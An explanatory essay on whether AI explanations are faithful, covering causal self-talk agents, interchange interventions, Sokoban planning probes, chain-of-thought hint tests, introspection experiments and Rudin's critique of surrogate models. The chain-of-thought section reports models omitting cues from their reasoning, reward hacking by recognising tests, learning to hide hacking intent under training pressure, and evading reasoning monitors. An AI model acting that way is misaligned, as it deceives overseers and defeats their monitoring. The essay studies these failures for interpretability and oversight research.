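Suppose the delivery robot is controlled by a neural network that has learned from a log of past rides how often the lift breaks down. An engineer trains a decoder, a small program that reads a named quantity from a network's internal activity, and gets a breakdown probability of 0.1. The network therefore contains this figure, but the robot may use it only for a monthly maintenance report and choose its route by the order of entries in its map file.

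Decoders can't settle this, as Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, point out, because they detect whether information is present and not whether the agent uses it. They define two measures of how well an agent's behaviour fits a report about its internal state:

- Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent behaves consistently with the report.
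- Causal faithfulness is the degree to which, after someone replaces the report with a different one, the agent behaves consistently with the replacement.

A robot that reports 0.1 and takes the ramp passes the correlational test, even if it chose the ramp because of its map file. To test causal faithfulness, the engineer would change the report to 0.02, which brings the lift's average down to 4.4 minutes, and see whether the robot now takes the lift.

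### An agent that has to rely on its own report

Roy and colleagues trained agents to find ducks in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck, identical to the others except for a made-up tag, such as "dax" or "kleeg", which the agent can read only by going in and looking. The agent starts in the central room with an instruction to find the duck with a particular tag. Touching any duck ends the trial, but only the right one earns a reward. The tags usually stay in place between trials and are shuffled about one time in ten, so an agent has to remember which duck is where to do well.

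The agents also learned to report the ducks' locations, either as a room label for each of the four tags or as a sentence about the tag they were looking for. The researchers used the true locations as the correct answers in training.

An ordinary decoder produces such reports from the agent's memory, but nothing in the agent depends on the decoder's output. Changing the report is like moving the needle on a fuel gauge by hand. The obvious remedy is to feed the report back into the agent, so that its next memory depends on the next observation x, the report z and the old memory m:

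m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t)

This hardly helps, because the old memory already contains everything in the report, and the agent has no reason to learn to use it.

Causal Self-Talk gives the agent a reason by resetting its memory. During training, the researchers replace m_t with m_0, the agent's memory from the start of the episode, before it had seen any ducks:

m′_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_0)

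The report is now the agent's only source of information about where the ducks are. Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training it to use that information:

- In the reinforcement learning version, resets happen while the agent is playing, with a 3 per cent chance at each step, and the agent learns from the rewards that follow.
- In the memory reconstruction version, the researchers simulate resets in recordings of past play. They train the agent to rebuild, from the report and the early memory, the memory it really had at the next step.
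- The policy distillation version also uses recordings, but trains the agent to choose the same actions after a reset as it would have chosen without one.

To measure causal faithfulness, the researchers inserted a report at the start of each trial that placed the tag in a random room, and recorded whether the agent went there next. An agent that ignored the report would go to that room about a quarter of the time. Feeding the report back without resets raised the rate only slightly above chance. When the reports were room labels, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially. When they were sentences, reinforcement learning worked best and policy distillation had a moderate effect, while memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning or had little effect. Ordinary decoders scored about as well as the new agents on the correlational measure, so that measure would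 not have revealed these differences in causal faithfulness.

The researchers had to erase an agent's memory whenever they inserted a report, because the agents had trained only with resets to the start of an episode. The result therefore shows that an agent will follow its report when it has no other information, but not that the report guides an agent whose memory is intact. If the memory indicated the red room and the report indicated the blue one, the agent might well go to the red room.

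After a complete reset, the report also has to contain everything the agent needs, which is realistic for four ducks but not for most tasks. Roy and colleagues suggest resetting to more recent memories instead. They also had correct answers readily available for training, and a task in which accurate reports helped the agent earn rewards. Even under these conditions, the reports covered only the agent's beliefs about the ducks. A full answer to "why did you go in there?" would also have to include the agent's goals and plans.

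### Swapping states between inputs

Researchers can also test a stated reason in a network that was not trained to report on itself. In causal abstraction, they write a simple model of how the network might reach its decisions and match each variable in that model to part of the network's internal activity. They then check whether changing that activity has the effect the simple model predicts. They usually change it with an "interchange intervention", in which they copy the activity from a run on one input into a run on another.

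Suppose that in the engineer's simple model, the robot works out the breakdown probability p from the lift's log, calculates the lift's average time as 4 + 20p, and takes the quicker route. The engineer picks two buildings, A and B, where the robot takes the ramp, and copies the state that seems to hold p from a run on building B into a run on building A.

| Run | p | Lift's average (minutes) | Ramp (minutes) | Simple model's prediction |
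|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 0.10 | 6.0 | 5.5 | Ramp |
| Building B | 0.02 | 4.4 | 4.2 | Ramp |
| Building A with B's state for p | 0.02 | 4.4 | 5.5 | Lift |

If the robot switches to the lift, the engineer has some evidence that it uses the stored probability. The robot took the ramp in both original runs, so accidentally copying B's decision couldn't have caused the switch. If the robot stays on the ramp, either the engineer has picked the wrong state or the robot doesn't use the probability in this way. Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the network does what the simple model predicts.

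Finding the right state is the hard part. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a hand-built network that takes two pairs of inputs and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. The variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to two neurons, whose values are equal exactly when that pair matches. Networks that learn from data tend to spread each variable over many neurons in overlapping patterns, so researchers search for a mathematical transformation, called an alignment map, that separates the variables. In a network that had learned this matching task, no grouping of individual neurons separated them, but treating the neurons' values as coordinates and rotating the axes did.

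### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that an unrestricted alignment map can match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof assumes that every layer of the network retains enough information to identify the input and can still lead to every possible answer, and that some more technical conditions hold.

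The robot with the map file shows how this can happen. Suppose the file lists the quicker route first in every building, so the robot always makes the choice that the simple model predicts. The robot's internal state may still contain the lift's log, even though the robot never uses it. A sufficiently flexible map could extract B's breakdown probability from the copied state, calculate that the lift would be quicker in building A, and put the network into whatever state makes it take the lift. The swap would succeed even though the map, rather than the network, had done the calculation.

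Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible map, they perfectly matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it, less accurately, to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

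They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and note that nothing guarantees it will work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this point. They accept the theorem, and even that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map would let someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also manage with arrows. As evidence that such predictions can work for networks, they cite research in which variables found with linear maps, a restricted class that includes rotations, helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task.

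This seems the right standard, but it has to be demanding. The maps for random language models had already succeeded on test sentences that the researchers held back from training, so a map has to work on inputs of a different kind, not just on new examples of the same kind.

A match is also better evidence that the network has learned something like the algorithm when it needs only a simple map. In one language model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on random and partly trained networks, which would show how good a match to expect when there is nothing to find.

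Many researchers allow only linear maps for this reason. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also create a connection that the network doesn't use. This requires only two patterns of activity, one that differs between two kinds of input and another that changes the output when altered. A map that combines them makes the difference between inputs appear to control the output.

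The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. A simple, plausible explanation is that it carries a one when the units add up to more than nine. If so, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the internal activity that represents "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with which such swaps worked well. But when they removed the two dimensions of activity the map picked out, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, compared with about 99.1 when they removed two random dimensions.

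The model apparently didn't need those dimensions much for addition. The small drop isn't conclusive, because the model may still carry ones in some other way, and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But other results suggest that the connection came from the map itself. The researchers could use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten. In another language model, they appeared to find a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, which no competent speaker of English follows.

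If swapping the robot's breakdown probability makes it switch routes, the engineer should therefore also remove that information and check whether the robot starts choosing badly.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The Sokoban studies combine several of these tests on an agent that learned without an explicit model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple decoders, to predict two things about each square on the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The agent's plans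 became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

The researchers then changed the agent's plans by adding patterns of activity to the network. Each answer a probe can give corresponds to a pattern, and adding that pattern at a square pushes the network towards that answer. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

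When the routes were for the agent itself, this worked 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers the researchers changed. Random patterns of similar strength worked about 30 per cent of the time. When the routes were for a box, it worked 56 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

Results were less clear on ordinary, difficult levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on a network of the same design.

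| Probe | Prediction score (out of 100) | Interventions that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

In the best case, an attempt counts as a success if the researchers could send the agent or a box in at least one other direction without making the puzzle obviously unsolvable. The network clearly represented the agent's future path, but changing that representation rarely changed what the agent did. An explanation based on that probe would often have predicted the agent's moves correctly while giving as the reason something that had little influence on them.

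A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct way to read the plans. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. In many of them, high activity on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Changing the channels for the agent's movement redirected it 53 per cent of the time, far more often than the probe had. The researchers think the rate was no higher because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The earlier probe's figure was therefore low partly because it missed the right activity, and partly because the agent uses this information only some of the time.

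The researchers also erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent. This helps to answer the worry about parasite features, because the network evidently relies on the path channels to play well. That worry also applies less to the earlier probes than to an alignment map, because the researchers trained the probes only to predict moves, not to make interventions succeed.

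The network builds a plan through the connections between its channels, which extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The researchers used this account to make a new prediction. When they strengthened the connections that extend paths, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

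If a user asks this agent "why not push the box straight up?", an answer such as "the path ran into a wall" could therefore be faithful in some cases. It would be harder to justify answering that the agent compared two complete plans and found the other one better. The 2024 study looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one, although Taufeeque and colleagues had low confidence in their conclusion that the network doesn't compare plans this way. The 2025 study left 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled. The network is small, with about 1.3 million parameters, and plays only one game.

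### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Those 21 channels are a reminder that even a well-tested explanation may cover only part of a decision. One way to measure the rest is to build a replacement model, in which components that people can interpret stand in for parts of the original network. The AI company Anthropic has used replacement models since 2025 to draw attribution graphs, which trace how such components affect one another and the output for a particular prompt. The components never reproduce the original activity exactly, so the researchers add an error term:

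error = original activity − replacement's activity

With the errors included, the replacement gives the same output as the original for that prompt. This would be true however poor the interpretable components were, so the agreement is not evidence for the explanation. To judge the explanation, we need to know how much of the output depends on the errors.

Even a small error can decide a close choice. Suppose the delivery robot's network estimates that the lift takes 6.0 minutes on average, and the interpretable components account for 5.4 of those minutes, or 90 per cent. The ramp takes 5.5 minutes, so the robot would have chosen the lift based on those components alone. It took the ramp because of the 0.6 minutes they don't explain.

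Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure the unexplained part by trying to prove that the network reaches a minimum level of accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn an explanation into a program that examines the network's weights and proves this minimum. They judge the explanation by how high the minimum is and how much computation the proof takes.

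Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. The only way to prove a network's accuracy without understanding how it works is to run it on every possible list, which takes nearly 17 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Someone who knows how the network finds the largest number can write a proof that covers many lists at once. But the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. The researchers found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds on accuracy.

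The same reasoning works for the robot. Suppose an engineer can show that its network puts the lift's average at 4 + 20p, give or take an unexplained error of at most 0.3 minutes, and that it compares this with exactly 5.5 minutes for the ramp. The robot must take the ramp if

4 + 20p − 0.3 > 5.5

which means that p is above 0.09. By the same calculation, it must take the lift if p is below 0.06. The engineer has proved this for every value in those ranges without running the robot once, but can't say what it will do in between. If a better explanation reduced the largest possible error to 0.1 minutes, the uncertain range would shrink to between 0.07 and 0.08.

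A proof also avoids a weakness of swaps, which is that a false explanation can pass if the alignment map is flexible. A valid proof that uses a false explanation still gives a true guarantee, though it may be too weak to be useful.

Weak guarantees are the main difficulty in practice. A network contains many small errors, with no pattern that a proof could use to show that they don't all push in the wrong direction. The proof has to allow for that possibility, and the allowances build up from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees. Their networks had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models, and they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks worked. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list incompleteness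 and scalability among the open problems in explaining networks from their internal workings.

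## What language models say about their own decisions

Suppose the delivery robot's owner replaces its route planner with a language model. A visitor who wants to know why the robot took the ramp can now read the model's own account, or self-report, which may take several forms:

- Before choosing, the model may write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought: "The lift averages 6 minutes and the ramp takes 5.5, so I'll take the ramp."
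- After choosing, it may explain the choice to the visitor.
- Researchers may have trained it to report on something inside its network, such as how much weight it gives to time and to battery use.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. A chain of thought written before a choice can therefore help cause it, although the model might have made the same choice whatever it wrote. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the choice, but it can still be faithful if it draws on whatever did. A model trained to report on its choices may do so in a separate conversation, where it can't reread them and has to rely on what training stored in the network.

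### Hints that the reasoning left out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 kinds of reasoning task fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote out arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

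In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

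Both experiments are good evidence that the reasoning omitted a cause, because adding the cue changed the answers. The rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answers. For example, a model might have ruled out two options by itself and used the cue only to choose between the others.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can make these omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses what happened when training put pressure on a model's chain of thought. The model, which was not Argon, came from a small training run that was not part of any product. It sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut that its designers didn't intend. A coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.

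According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with no visible reasoning to penalise, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

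If the 26 per cent rise in signs of hacking means 26 per cent more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. An engineer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates the reward a model gets for its final output from the reward it gets for its written reasoning. This distinction helps explain Google's result. If hacking raises the output reward and mentioning the hack lowers the reasoning reward, the model gets the most reward by hacking without mentioning it. OpenAI had already found something similar. According to the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, its models learned to hide their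 intent under enough pressure not to mention hacks, and they kept hacking.

thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Argon can often get past such a monitor when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance gives some protection, as long as models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra needs to write its reasoning down. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it could solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". A chain of thought that leaves out most of the work can't explain the answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

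### Explanations that help people predict the model

Hint tests are becoming less informative because newer models follow hints less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other decisions. A faithful explanation of how a model judged one patient, for example, should make its judgment of a similar patient easier to predict.

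The researchers turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees the question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer a related question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The related question comes from the same dataset, and the two cases differ in at most two features. If the predictor's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

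NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the predictor gets 70 out of 100 cases right without explanations and 79 right with them. The explanations removed 9 of the 30 errors, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. If the explanations had made the predictor worse, the gain would be negative.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. They randomly varied whether a model gave its explanation before or after its answer. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent when averaged over five predictors. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations.

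Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with the 35.6 per cent achieved with the model's explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Some explanations were also highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. This was true of about 15 per cent of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9 per cent of those from the leading proprietary models.

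In one driving dilemma, a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, and said that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill four women. The stated principle still favoured continuing straight, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A preference for sparing women would fit both choices, but GPT-5.2's explanation didn't mention one.

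When Mayne and colleagues looked at predictions of people's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age didn't. This gives little sign that the models were hiding social biases. They seem to have had more trouble describing how they used the factors most relevant to the task. Explanations were least useful for the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

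### Why a good forecast is not enough

An explanation can help people predict what a model will do without being faithful to how the model decides. Suppose a robot always takes the first route listed in its map file. If the quicker route were always listed first, the explanation "I took the quicker route" would help people predict the robot's choices correctly, even though the robot never compares how long the routes take.

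The same problem could arise in the medical questions, because the paired cases differ only in features that the dataset records. If a diagnosis also depended on how the researchers phrased the question, an explanation that left this out could still score well. A hint test can catch such an omission, but only if someone suspects the factor and changes it. A doctor who wants to know how the model will judge the next patient may care most about how much the explanations improve prediction, while an investigator who suspects that something improper influenced a diagnosis needs the hint test.

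These results are also hard to extend to an agent that has spent hours operating someone's software. Mayne and colleagues asked only questions with two possible answers, and they describe free-form text as an open problem. In a long task, each choice changes the situation for the next, so it's unclear what would count as a similar case. The agent may also have to reconstruct its reasons for an early step from whatever record it has kept.

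### What a model knows that an observer doesn't

A model might explain an answer well because it has information about itself, or because it can infer what would lead anyone to that answer. Outside observers in Nisbett and Wilson's work could make such inferences about people. Privileged access is self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. To test for it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different model family.

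| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in all five families. This was true even for Gemma 3, which writes no separate chain of thought that could give it an advantage. But explanations from a model with no inside knowledge provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit apparently comes from general knowledge about which facts are relevant to heart disease or income, and how models tend to use those facts.

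Other researchers have found that models can have an advantage in predicting or explaining themselves after special training. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, for example whether its answer to a question would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first from the same record of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and continued to do so after the researchers changed its behaviour. The method worked only for simple tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to explain internal workings, using measurements of those workings as the correct answers. Models generally learned to explain their own workings better than those of other models.

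Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Binder and colleagues' model could have predicted its answer by simulation, answering the question privately and then describing the result. That requires privileged access, since no other model would simulate its answer as well. But a model that can predict its answer can't necessarily identify what led to it. The delivery robot could correctly predict that it will take the ramp without being able to report the lift's breakdowns.

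Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, which requires a self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same or less computation. For example, a model may correctly judge from its own text whether its output was set to be more or less random, but another model could make the same judgement by reading that text. Song and colleagues found that some apparent successes fail this test.

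Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment on internal states. Its designers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but so did simple classifiers that used only the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them. When Singh and colleagues used an internal measure unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. In the original experiment, it had probably learned to sort the sentences by meaning.

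### Detecting an injected thought

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) tried to rule out such shortcuts by changing the network itself. Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind and, on some trials, added a pattern of activity that represented a concept. The most capable Claude model at the time detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed there had been one.

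The prompt didn't reveal which trials had an injection, so a correct report must have depended on the model's internal state. Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the model detected, because in Lindsey's experiment "someone has altered my activity" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but nothing was injected.

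Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's version of Claude, which isn't available outside Anthropic, but Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern of few false alarms and some successful detections. Both also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. The models seem to have detected an anomaly but not its source.

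*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found even less in eight smaller models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. Ferrara asked each model whether its computation had changed, sometimes after a real change and sometimes after none. The models gave a changed run a higher score than an unchanged one 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, and guessing would give 50%.

The networks nevertheless contained the information. A simple probe detected the changes with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75.0 per cent in another. One model gave the same answer on every trial but was less confident when there had been a change. After training on the task, a model correctly identified all 100 changed runs, including some with kinds of change it hadn't seen in training, and all 100 unchanged runs. Ferrara concludes that the untrained models lack a route from the internal state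 to the report.

Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states as states. A simple rule that prints "my activity was altered" whenever the activity exceeds some level would also score well. This is a fair objection to claims about self-awareness, but explaining a decision requires less. If the stored breakdown rate made the robot take the ramp and also makes it report "the lift breaks down too often", the report is faithful even if the robot does not represent itself as having a belief about lifts.

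### Explanations that keep up with the model

Models can also learn to report which parts of a question influenced them. However, training a model to explain its behaviour may change that behaviour. If the model learned from explanations of its earlier behaviour, the explanations it gives after training could be out of date.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions like "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They found the correct replies by running the original model with and without the hint. They used similar questions about moral judgements of people's stories, which could depend on whether the story was in the first person, and about whether the model would refuse a request if the user had a different role. Training minimised

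error in the explanations + λ × change in the model's behaviour

where λ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. It still changed somewhat. On new questions where the original and trained models behaved differently, the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. The training examples had described only the original model, so it can't have been merely repeating what it had learned about that model.

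With λ at zero, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues think the training explanations have to stay mostly true of the model as it changes, though one of their experiments, which used different learning rates, suggests that this is not a full explanation.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the answer and the explanation had a shared cause. In the hint task, they copied internal activity from one question to another, a little at a time, and measured the effect on both. Copies that had a large effect on one tended to have a large effect on the other, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero, which gives some idea of how much overlap can arise because both tasks involve reading the same question. The higher figure suggests that the explanation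 partly reuses the computation behind the answer, though they don't claim that the model is aware of that computation. The explanation answers only a narrow question about one cue, but that is still useful to a visitor who asks whether the robot would have taken the ramp if the lift hadn't broken down.

### Where a model stores its preferences

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look inside models that report on themselves accurately and compare them with models that don't. They trained language models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers gave each character random weights p₁ to p₅, and the correct choice was the machine with the higher value of

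U = Σ pᵢ × (attribute i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1)

The models saw the choices but not the weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't infer them from common sense about washing machines. The researchers later asked each model, in a separate conversation, to state the weights, and compared its reply with the weights that best fitted its actual choices.

Partway through training, Qwen3-32B already chose well, and the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights. But the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. It had not been trained to report anything, whereas the duck-finding agents trained with Causal Self-Talk had learned from correct reports. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well but did not learn to report their weights.

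Atkinson and colleagues call a report "grounded" if it arises from the process it describes. To look for grounding, they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. In each pair, one model was built on the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other on the late version. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the late version reported their weights accurately.

The researchers then estimated how much each newly trained part of a network contributed to its choices and to its reports. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 contributed most to the reports, but layer 49 contributed most to the choices. On a scale where 1 means that choices and reports used the parts in identical proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This measurement doesn't require anyone to read the reports,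 so it might help where nobody can check them against behaviour.

But every model that reported accurately was built on the late version and every one that reported inaccurately on the early version, so the difference might come from longer training in general. Another experiment makes this less likely. Training all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B didn't teach it to report its weights accurately, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports markedly more accurate. Storing the preferences in earlier layers seems to let the parts of the network that produce the reports use them. These preferences are simple sums of five weights, though, and a model that had learned its habits from ordinary text might not store its reasons in any one place.

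## Whether a false but simple model can explain

The rule "take the ramp when loaded" matched 95 of the delivery robot's 100 logged choices, but it gave the wrong reason for all of them, because the robot never considers its load. Companies can explain automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail, with surrogates of the same kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should rely on them for that. A "black box" here is a model that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or secret. The argument runs roughly as follows:

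1. An explanation model that is simpler than the black box must disagree with it somewhere. If it never did, people could use the explanation model and drop the black box.
2. Where the two disagree, the explanation is wrong.
3. Nobody can be sure which explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust them, or the black box they are supposed to explain.
4. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore use a model they can understand directly.

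### Does simpler mean wrong?

The first step is not strictly true. A network might have learned a simple rule in a complicated way, and a simple model could then match it everywhere. Rudin answers that the simple model should replace the network. That is a good answer when an explanation is meant to stand in for the whole black box, but many explanations cover much less. The statement "The ramp averages 5.5 minutes and the lift averages 6" makes no prediction about other buildings, so it can't be wrong about them. It is true even though it leaves out nearly everything in the robot's model. A sound simplification also leaves things out, but its bounds still hold in the full model.

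Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time and is therefore wrong 10 per cent of the time. But anyone explaining a particular decision already knows what the black box decided. If a bank refused a loan that the explanation model would have approved, the bank can see the mismatch and withhold the explanation. Errors among the other 90 per cent are more worrying, because the explanation model may reach the same answer as the black box for a different reason.

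Rudin's own main example is an error of this kind. COMPAS is a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems not to be linear, and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A rule like "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match a system's predictions well even if the system never used race.

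Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The engineer's rule about loads would be a good summary of the robot's trips. A defendant may care about a racial pattern in a system's scores, whatever causes it, but the summary doesn't show what someone would have to change to remove the pattern.

A black box can be trustworthy even if its explanations aren't. A hospital can test whether a system's diagnoses are correct without knowing how it makes them. Rudin's better reasons to worry about black boxes are mostly practical. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being entered wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms will contain a mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges may not know this, and even those who do can't easily work out how far to adjust a secret score. Adding a surrogate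 to explain a black box also gives engineers two models to debug when something goes wrong.

### Using a readable model from the start

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences; or
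- of any age, with more than three prior offences.

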